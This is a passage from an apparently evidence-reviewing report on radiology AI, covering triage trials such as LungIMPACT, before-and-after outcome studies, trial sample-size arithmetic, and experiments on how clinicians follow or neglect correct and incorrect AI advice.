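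Liew (2026) reports a far bigger time saving at a Singapore hospital. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual way, then reported on the same X-rays again at least four weeks later, with Lunit's findings already entered in a template and the list sorted by urgency. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays.

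Much of this may come from the set-up. The first round was live work, while the second was a repeat of stored images, timed by a different computer system. The study did not measure accuracy. The radiologists deleted at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases, so they were not simply accepting its flags, but they added a finding of their own in only 3%. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists, who approved normal X-rays in 12 seconds, may not have looked long enough to notice what it missed.

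## The English randomised trial of AI-ordered reading queues

The Seoul trial tested AI as an aid for the person reading the X-ray. The other common use is letting software decide which X-ray gets read first. The largest randomised trial of this use, LungIMPACT, took place in England after the emergency phase of the pandemic, among people who might have lung cancer. It used qXR, the software that researchers in Milan had tried on COVID-19 patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that reordering the queue got X-rays reported sooner but made no measurable difference to what happened next.

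### Switching the queue on and off

Between July 2023 and December 2024, five National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts used qXR on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The original plan was for eight trusts over 12 months, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023).

Each weekday at each site was randomly assigned to have the software's alerts on or off. When alerts were on, the software sent one to the reading list for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report that X-ray at once. The software analysed every X-ray on all trial days, and the reader could always see its marks. The trial therefore isolated the effect of the alerts and can't show how using AI compares with using none.

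Randomising days avoids the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison, because busy seasons and staff shortages affect both groups about equally. But X-rays from "on" and "off" days waited in the same backlog. A typical X-ray waited one to two days for a report, so a flagged X-ray from Tuesday could overtake an unflagged one from Monday. X-rays from "on" days were probably reported sooner partly because those from "off" days were delayed. If so, the difference between the groups is larger than the benefit a hospital would get from leaving the alerts on permanently.

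### Thirteen hours out of 53 days

The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients. These are the median times from the X-ray:

| Time to | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis (558 patients) | 44 days | 46 days |
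| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups.

A saving of 13 hours is about 1% of the 53-day (1,272-hour) wait for a CT. That comparison somewhat understates the saving, because the 53-day figure includes many scans that had nothing to do with the X-ray, such as those after a later emergency visit. Woznitza and colleagues checked the records by hand and found that none of the scans done more than 14 days after the X-ray had been prompted by it. Among the scans done within 14 days, the median wait was 8 days (192 hours), and 13 hours is about 7% of that.

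Even a 7% gain would have been too small for the trial to detect. For scans within 14 days, the confidence interval for time to CT ran from 9% shorter to 10% longer. The 13-hour gain may have been lost before the patient reached the scanner, or it may have shortened the time to CT by too little to detect. The trial rules out a three-day gain in time to CT, which the investigators had defined as clinically meaningful. It also makes a 10-day gain in time to diagnosis, which they had designed it to detect, very unlikely.

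The one possible effect in the counts is on CT scans. About 3.4% of patients on "on" days had a CT within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on "off" days, or four more per 1,000. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if patients were independent, but patients scanned on the same day share staff and a scanner, and the published analysis does not test the difference. Faster reports may have brought some scans forward, or readers who saw an alert may have ordered more of them. Despite the extra scans, cancer diagnoses were about equally common in both groups (0.63% and 0.66%).

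In late 2024, Woznitza presented an interim analysis of 2,750 CT scans in which time to CT was 27% shorter with the alerts, a statistically significant difference (Carey, *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*). The advantage disappeared in the final analysis of 13,347 scans.

### A one-hour gain that halved the wait

Woznitza explained the result in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Staff have to tell the patient, book the CT, find a clinic slot and hold a meeting of specialists. England's national pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had a CT within 72 hours, 241 with the alerts on and 236 with them off.

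An earlier trial, which did not use AI, supports this explanation. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, studied 8,682 X-rays at one London hospital. In randomly chosen half-day sessions, specially trained radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. In the other sessions, they reported within 24 hours, as usual.

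The median time to a report was under an hour in the first group and one hour in the second, so reports came only slightly sooner. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in the first group and 63 in the second, a difference too large for the faster reports to explain. More likely, patients in the first group were diagnosed sooner because they were still in the building when the result arrived and could go straight to the scanner. The trial had only 49 cancers, so the true gain could be much smaller than 31 days, but the result still differs strikingly from LungIMPACT's.

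The LungIMPACT investigators had hoped for something similar. Their registration says that on days when AI prioritisation was on, patients might be asked to wait while staff checked the result, and might have a CT the same day. But the median reporting time was 34 hours, so most patients must have gone home by then. The investigators wanted to test the software rather than a reorganised service, so they did not require hospitals to act on an alert at once. This was a reasonable choice, but it means the trial did not test the effect of requiring an immediate response.

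Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use X-ray software to prioritise the queue for patients sent by family doctors. They expect the same result from other companies' products, because qXR flagged most of the cancers and a more accurate program could not have moved many more of them up the list. If a hospital wants faster diagnosis, they suggest that a person should immediately review every X-ray the AI flags, with the follow-up tests already arranged.

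### Where the software and the readers disagreed

The software's findings differed from the final report on at least one point for 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended no action for 21,511. The paper's abstract gives the number needing action as 6,750, but the recommendations listed in the paper add up to 4,994. The higher figure seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Most of the 4,994 were incidental findings for the family doctor, and 672 were suspected lung cancers.

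The flag for opacities is the most relevant to a pandemic. The software flagged opacities on at least 19,215 X-rays, more than a fifth of the total, and the reviewers agreed with 7,931 of those flags (41%). The true share is probably higher, because these counts leave out X-rays on which the software and the report agreed about everything. Still, reordering the queue helps each flagged patient less when the software flags so many.

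Disagreements between the software and the readers may matter more to patients than reading order. In 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer, the software flagged the X-ray as abnormal but readers reported it as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both identified an abnormality. If readers could have recognised these cancers from the software's marks, the patients might have gained about two months, whereas changing the reading order might have gained them 13 hours.

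That assumption is very uncertain. The investigators made this comparison after seeing the data, and "abnormal" meant abnormal for any reason, so the software may have flagged an enlarged heart and not the tumour. The investigators knew of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made an error. The readers also saw the software's marks and dismissed them, probably because so many other marks were false alarms.

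### Would a pandemic be different?

There is a good argument that the result also applies during a COVID-19 surge. The intervention would be the same, and a surge slows the later steps because beds, nurses and isolation rooms run short. If the NHS could not use 13 extra hours in an ordinary year, an overwhelmed hospital seems unlikely to make better use of 30 extra minutes.

The opposite argument is that in an emergency department, a wait of hours for a report can be a large part of the total delay. The patient is nearby, and a doctor who learns of a pneumonia can move them or start treatment within minutes. In LungIMPACT, by contrast, the next step after a report was usually a phone call and an appointment.

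Both arguments can be right, depending on what the patient is waiting for. Suppose a hospital moves a patient to an isolation room once the X-ray report is ready and a room is free. The move happens at the later of the two times. In this invented example, reordering the queue brings the report forward by two hours:

| | Report, usual order | Report, AI order | Room free | Patient moves sooner by |
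|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with spare rooms | 3 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Busy hospital | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Full hospital | 3 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | Nothing |

The software performs identically in all three hospitals. It helps most where there are too few radiologists but enough rooms, which may be more likely in the first days of a wave than at its peak.

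Treatment can also start before the X-ray report. A breathless patient gets oxygen straight away, and emergency doctors often look at the X-ray themselves, as they did in San Diego. Imaging Technology News (2019) describes waits of 20 minutes or more for an emergency X-ray reading, which may delay antibiotics for very sick pneumonia patients. Waiting for the report can therefore hold up treatment, but where the wait is 20 minutes, the software can save at most 20 minutes.

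The closest randomised evidence from emergency care concerns strokes. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that looks for a blocked artery on CT scans of the head and neck. Four Houston hospitals switched it on one after another in a mostly random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Each hospital's patients from before the switch serve as a comparison group, and the staggered dates help separate the software's effect from changes that affect all the hospitals at once.

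Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, treatment began 11 minutes sooner with the software. The usual wait was about 100 minutes, so the gain was about 11% of the wait instead of 1%. One likely reason is that the alert went to the phones of the whole stroke team, including the people who would treat the patient. An alert in a radiologist's reading list reaches only one person, who then has to pass the message on.

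Length of stay and disability after 90 days did not clearly change. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cannot fully explain this, and an 11-minute gain in speed is very unlikely to have caused such a large drop. They note that the trial was probably too small to detect the effect of such a modest gain on patients' recovery. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, a pooled analysis of studies of the same product, found no significant difference in deaths, disability or length of stay.

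### Shorter stays and fewer deaths after the software arrived

Some before-and-after studies do report better outcomes. Petry, Lansky and colleagues (2022), in *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE*, looked at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, which installed software from the company Aidoc to alert radiologists to brain haemorrhages and lung clots on CT scans. They compared average stays, in days, before and after each part of the software went live:

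| Patients | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage | 10.92 | 9.62 | −1.30 |
| Head CT but no haemorrhage | 9.19 | 8.73 | −0.46 |
| Hip fracture, same periods | 7.26 | 6.66 | −0.60 |
| Lung clot | 7.91 | 5.83 | −2.07 |
| Chest CT but no clot | 9.24 | 9.72 | +0.49 |
| Hip fracture, same periods | 6.90 | 6.69 | −0.21 |

Stays for hip fractures also fell, although software that reads head and chest scans can't shorten the stay of someone with a broken hip. Petry and colleagues mention other efforts to send patients home earlier. Stays for brain haemorrhage fell by about 0.8 days more than stays for patients who had a head CT but no haemorrhage, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

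The result for lung clots is harder to dismiss, because stays for the comparison patients did not fall significantly. But two days is a very large effect for a faster alert. At the Chicago hospital described earlier, similar software saved 22 minutes per report on scans with a clot, and only during working hours. Petry and colleagues did not measure reporting times, so it is unknown whether the alerts saved even that much.

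The software may have found small clots that radiologists used to miss, which would have shortened the average stay by adding mildly ill patients. Petry and colleagues doubt this because they saw no sign of it in the number of admissions, and the number of clot patients fell from 230 to 170. They did not check whether patients recovered equally well, which matters because early deaths also shorten the average stay.

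The University of Alabama at Birmingham, another Aidoc customer, tested the company's brain-haemorrhage tool on nearly 10,000 head CTs from 2021. Radiologists were slightly less accurate with the tool, and reports on scans that showed a haemorrhage took longer on average, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

*The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) makes the most dramatic claim. It reports that deaths within 30 days of a brain haemorrhage fell from 27.7% to 17.5% after Sheba Medical Center in Israel installed Aidoc's software. Average reporting time fell by only about an eighth, which could be due to chance. The share of patients taking anti-clotting drugs, which make a brain haemorrhage more dangerous, also fell, from 42% to 29%.

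Kotovich and colleagues left patients who died *after* 30 days out of the 30-day death rates, although these patients should have been counted as survivors because they were alive at 30 days. This removed 61 patients from the earlier group but only 23 from the later one, probably because the earlier patients had been followed for longer. With everyone included, the death rate fell from 21.8% (63 of 289) to 16.1% (48 of 298), a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

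### Studies of chest X-rays in emergency departments

A study from a Spanish regional hospital is closer to the pandemic setting. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) describes the results, which Jorge Treviño Soruco's team presented at a congress in May. The hospital compared about 5,100 emergency chest X-rays from August to December 2024 with a similar number taken in the same months of 2025, after it installed AI triage. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% to 4.2%, and the share of patients who had a chest CT hardly changed (5.6% and 5.4%).

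The stable CT rate is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that AI flags will lead to many more scans. The fall in referrals is harder to judge, because doctors may have stopped referring people who didn't need a specialist, or they may have trusted a clear AI result and not referred some who did. Different infections may also have been circulating in the two autumns. The results as described don't include treatment times or patient outcomes, so they can't show whether patients were better off.

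Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, has a randomised trial of a radiology dashboard in emergency departments. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Grasshopper* (registration NCT06785246), the dashboard shows the radiologist selected notes, laboratory values and vital signs from the patient's record beside the chest X-ray. It does not reorder the queue. The aim is to give radiologists enough clinical context, such as a fever or a blood count, to write "pneumonia" where they might otherwise have written "opacities".

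Like Houston's, the trial has a stepped-wedge design. It covers 15 service areas and about 300 radiologists. According to the Permanente Medical Group's *Radiology Research Newsletter* (2024), the investigators predicted about 4,000 more specific reports a year, which would lead to about 1,000 fewer prescriptions for antibiotics and diuretics and a similar reduction in CT scans. Prescriptions reflect patients' care more directly than the accuracy of reports does. The trial began in January 2024 and was due to finish in December 2025. Its registration, as copied by the trial-listing site Syfrah (2025), has not changed since January 2025 and still lists the trial as enrolling by invitation.

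A trial called ACER would fit the question much better. It is designed to randomly assign 10,000 patients to chest X-ray reporting with or without AI triage and AI-drafted reports. Its outcomes include time to hospital discharge and readmission within 30 days, according to Syfrah (2024). ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiography (ACER)* lists it as not yet enrolling. ACER is probably part of the same project as Liew's Singapore reading study, which measured only reporting speed, because the two share an ethics approval number.

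### Why researchers rarely count deaths

None of these trials has death as its main outcome. The reason is mostly arithmetic. To compare two death rates, p₁ and p₂, researchers can estimate the number of patients they need in each group with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. For a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%:

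n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0819) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500 patients per group

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the trial.

A trial that randomises days needs more patients still. People who come in on the same day meet the same tired staff and the same shortage of beds, so their outcomes are slightly alike and each additional patient adds less information. Researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per day at one hospital and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 patients a day and a ρ of 0.01, both invented for illustration, the multiplier is 1.19:

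| Fall in deaths | Per group, patients randomised | Per group, days randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 3,800 |
| 10% to 9% | 13,500 | 16,000 |
| 10% to 9.5% | 55,200 | 65,700 |

Changing the reading order is unlikely to lower the death rate by even one percentage point. If an earlier report changes treatment for one patient in 20, the death rate among those patients would have to fall by 20 percentage points to lower the overall rate by one point. Few pneumonia treatments could reduce deaths that much by being started an hour sooner.

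The same formula gives a reason to distrust small studies that report fewer deaths. With about 290 patients in each period, as at Sheba, a study can reliably detect only a fall of about 10 percentage points or more from a starting rate of 27.7%. It would usually miss a smaller, more believable benefit, so significant results from studies of this size tend to be implausibly large.

Trials can study times with fewer patients. A trial that randomises patients individually needs about 1,600 per group to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a modest shift in a waiting time. That makes reporting time an attractive outcome, but LungIMPACT shows that a clear improvement in it can make little difference to patients.

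The number of patients needed does not by itself rule out a trial with deaths as its outcome, at least in a pandemic. The trial in the middle row of the table would need 32,000 patients in total, which 20 hospitals seeing 20 patients a day each would reach in 80 days. LungIMPACT enrolled far more than 32,000 patients without asking each one for consent, and only one person opted out.

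## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

The Seoul trial found no measurable difference between trainees who had AI help and trainees who did not. An average like that can conceal opposite effects, because correct advice may help some patients while wrong advice harms others. To study the harm separately, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, and the simplest way is to decide in advance which advice will be wrong.

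### Sham results on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but a researcher had chosen every "AI" result in advance. Twelve of these results were wrong, marking eight patients without cancer "abnormal" and four with cancer "normal".

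In one session the radiologists heard that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session the result stayed on file and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray marked abnormal. These are the error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong results:

| Session | Cancers missed (4 X-rays) | Needless CTs recommended (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
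| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the analysis includes only the other five. Each read the same four cancer X-rays in every session, for a total of 20 readings per session. They missed the cancer in at most about one of the 20 readings without AI, and in roughly four to seven when shown the wrong AI results. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

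The radiologists wanted a CT for half of the eight cancer-free patients even without AI, so those X-rays must have looked suspicious. The missed cancers are more worrying, because the radiologists had found nearly all of them unaided, then overlooked many when the word "Normal" appeared in the corner of the image and the experimenter read it aloud.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that showing a box and deleting the AI's result both reduced the harm, but the evidence is weak. With the box, the radiologists missed two or three fewer cancers per 20 readings. Those X-rays had no box, because the sham AI had called them normal. The team suggests that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, so they were fresher when they read the unmarked ones. That is possible, but the box session always came last, so the radiologists may have done better because they had already seen every X-ray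 three times. Deleting the result prevented about two needless CTs per 40 readings, and its effect on missed cancers could be due to chance.

### Experience helps, but only partly

In a larger experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

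| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the rest but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

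The experiment does not show that wrong advice lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by 60 percentage points, because nobody read without AI. Part of the gap could come from correct suggestions raising accuracy, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. Differences in difficulty are a more serious problem when researchers use a real program's errors, because software and people often struggle with the same images. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), for example, doctors did much worse on the cases that the AI got wrong, but they did about equally badly on those cases without AI.

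AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The problem may be partly that they stop searching. If so, telling them to weigh the AI's opinion more carefully won't help with a tumour they never looked at.

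In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison, because the same nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, and on half of the scans the program marked one that wasn't there. The three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the program and 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the program and 21 times with it. The three most experienced radiologists gave the "certainly normal" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

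The program misled the inexperienced radiologists most, but it also helped them most, raising their detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. A hospital that kept the software away from its beginners would avoid the false alarms but lose the added detections.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the software is wrong. These experiments include far more errors than a good product would make, and real screening programmes can do well despite automation bias. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The Swedish radiologists presumably followed some wrong advice too, but the correct advice more than made up for it. A COVID-19 tool that lost much of its accuracy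 at a new hospital would not have given enough correct advice to make up for the wrong advice that clinicians followed.

### Bad advice from a colleague

Doctors may follow bad advice whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this online with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients using a chest X-ray, a short history and advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a program called CHEST-AI and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist, "Dr. S. Johnson".

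The label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. A hospital whose staff say they distrust the software therefore can't assume that they will catch its mistakes. (Cırıl and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that the AI label itself lowered accuracy, which is not what it found.)

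The published shares imply that radiologists rejected the wrong advice about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 38%. With correct advice, their accuracy was about 90% and 75%. The gap between accuracy with correct and wrong advice was especially large for X-rays with disease in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. The 50% and 38% figures overstate accuracy, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the doctor replaced it with a different wrong one.

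Gaube and colleagues call 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors "susceptible" because they followed the wrong advice both times they received it. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following each piece of wrong advice, 25% would follow both pieces and 25% would reject both. In the study, 28% followed both and 28% rejected both. Most of the apparent difference between gullible and critical radiologists could therefore be luck, and a hospital could not identify its gullible readers with a test this short.

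### A biased model, and whether explanations help

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians on a task closer to the work of a COVID-19 ward. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. The clinicians used each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

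Each clinician was to judge two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the team had biased on purpose. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. This is the kind of shortcut that many COVID-19 models learned by accident. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from there in percentage points:

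| | No heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the accurate model raised it. If a hospital's software behaved like the biased model for 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of patients and like the accurate one for the rest, clinicians who saw no heat maps would be about as accurate as they were without the software. Software that helped with three-quarters of patients could therefore still make its users less accurate overall. The calculation is rough and rests on written cases, but a tool that relies on patients' age or the direction of the X-ray beam could easily mislead doctors in a fifth of cases.

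Clinicians' accuracy with the biased model was only 2.3 points higher with heat maps than without them. The true effect could be anything from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a worthwhile partial benefit remains possible. For the age-biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age, so a clinician could in principle have seen that the model was not relying on the lungs. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician might notice a highlighted rib, for example, without realizing that the model has guessed the patient's age.

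Other experiments are no more encouraging about explanations:

- Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers and students on X-rays of the arm and hand. The software had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, much like many COVID-19 models at new hospitals. Heat maps and stated diagnoses generally improved accuracy, but not when the software was wrong.
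- *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that adding an explanation did not significantly change how closely doctors followed the AI's suggestion. It also cites a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately bad advice.
- *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for doctors outside radiology, but, as the title indicates, from advice that was correct.

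Explanations may make good advice more useful. There is little sign here that they make bad advice easier to recognise.

### Ignoring correct advice

Doctors also reject correct advice, so telling them to trust the software less would not solve the problem. In the English trial of reading queues, the software flagged some X-rays of people with lung cancer that readers then reported as normal.

Cırıl and colleagues' Turkish simulation shows the same tendency in emergency departments. The 231 doctors first read each of 20 X-rays alone, then saw the software's result and said whether they would order a CT. Five of the patients had a small collapsed lung, which doctors missed 339 times when reading alone. After seeing the software's correct alert, they said they would order a CT in 211 of those cases (62%) but not in the other 128. The simulation can't show automation bias, because it used only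 X-rays that the software had classified correctly.

Some of the 128 may have believed the alert but seen no need for a scan, since the second question was about ordering a CT, not about the diagnosis. In nearly a third of the pairs, the two answers also contradicted each other, partly because there was no clear option for doctors who decided to order a CT because of the AI. The true share of ignored alerts could therefore be well below 38%.

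Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released as a 2023 working paper, studied under-reliance in most detail. They paid teleradiology companies to recruit most of their 227 radiologists and had them read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history did. (Here "accurate" means agreeing with the average opinion of five chest specialists.)

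The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, and they improved when the AI was very confident or when they were unsure themselves. They got worse when the AI was uncertain or when they had been confident. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with a formula:

log O = b × log A + d × log H

H is the odds of disease after the radiologist's own reading, and O is the odds after seeing the AI's result. A is how many times likelier that result is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. The weights given to the AI's result and the radiologist's own reading are b and d, and both equal 1 when the radiologist combines the evidence correctly. If b is larger than d, the radiologist gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, which is automation bias. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives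 the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They found that radiologists showed automation neglect on average.

They also found that radiologists treated the AI as an independent witness, although it had looked at the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1. The AI then flags the same shadow. Across all patients, a flag is four times as likely in those with pneumonia. Among patients whose shadow the radiologist has already noticed, it is only 1.5 times as likely, because it adds little that is new. These invented numbers give:

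| How the radiologist combines them | Final odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Counting the shadow twice | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Counting it twice, with half weight for the AI (b = 0.5) | 4 × √4 = 8 to 1 | 89% |

In this example the two mistakes partly cancel, but they do not always. If radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its advice would still do some good, but counting the same evidence twice can make them do worse with the AI than without it.

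These results are compatible with the sham experiments, because a doctor can underuse an AI on average and still make particular mistakes by following it. Following wrong advice can also be reasonable. Bernstein and colleagues' sham AI was right on 78 of 90 X-rays, so a sensible reader who could not tell which results were wrong would have gone along with some of them. The sham experiments show that wrong advice does harm, but not how much doctors should distrust a given program.

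Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. An overwhelmed hospital might welcome the time this would save its radiologists. But the hospital would need software that had proved better than its own radiologists on its own patients, and none of the COVID-19 tools described earlier had done so.

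### What a surge may add

The experiments varied the advice and the readers, but not the pressure the readers worked under. Bernstein's radiologists often took part on days set aside for administration or research, so they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. Agarwal's radiologists had no explicit time limit. Brady and colleagues warn about fatigue and short staffing, but they base this on expert judgement rather than an experiment. Cırıl and colleagues, citing older research on automation in general, say that people check a machine less as time pressure and mental load increase.

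The closest evidence from real care concerns lung clots. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 CT scans at one health system. The system introduced clot-detection software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, so the rollout overlapped with the pandemic. When the software found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert. The radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year and 12% in the second. Meanwhile, the number of scans rose by 16%, and the monthly number per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4.

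Busier radiologists may have stopped checking. They may also have learned that the alerts were usually right, and during the study the company improved how the software displayed them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say they can't separate learning from automation bias. Patients' death rates hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, but death rates are a crude measure of reading errors.

Radiologists accepted 84% of the positive findings overall, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they were right to. A meta-analysis cited in the paper puts the average sensitivity of such software at 88% and its specificity at 86%. If this product performed at that average and one patient in ten had a clot, about 41% of its positive findings would be correct, and an 84% acceptance rate would be alarming. The same rate could be entirely appropriate if the product is much more specific than average.

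None of the COVID-19 deployments described earlier measured automation bias. Doctors in San Diego, who saw the heat map beside the X-ray, said whether it had contributed to a decision, but nobody checked whether the heat map was right. The Seoul trial's main results do not separate the X-rays that the software got wrong from the rest.

The idea that a surge makes automation bias worse is therefore an inference, and it is best supported for redeployed staff. Inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, and doctors outside radiology rejected less of the wrong advice in Gaube's study than radiologists did. A surgeon covering a COVID-19 ward at night would probably be more like these groups than like a senior radiologist.

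The effect of an unfamiliar disease on how clinicians respond to AI errors is less clear. In early 2020, even senior radiologists had seen few cases of COVID-19. Their general experience may have protected them from accepting those errors, but every experiment here used conditions that radiologists already knew. Slow PCR results would also have delayed the feedback doctors use to learn where a program fails. The evidence here is weakest on the effects of workload.

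At the height of a wave, accepting flags without checking them is less harmful than in a quiet month because more of them are correct. Trusting a clear result is more harmful because more of the unflagged patients are ill: 5.3% at the height of the wave, compared with 1.2% in a quiet month, for the hypothetical tool from the first section. The eye-tracking result suggests that readers also look less carefully when there is no flag.

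### Reading first, training and audits

One safeguard would be to make doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's. Sánchez recommends forming a view first, but presents this as a framework, not a tested method. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing advice only on request and call for research on this. Rainey's participants answered before they saw the heat map or the diagnosis, and the software still did not help them when it was wrong. However, the study was not a fair test of reading first because no comparison group saw the AI's output from the start.

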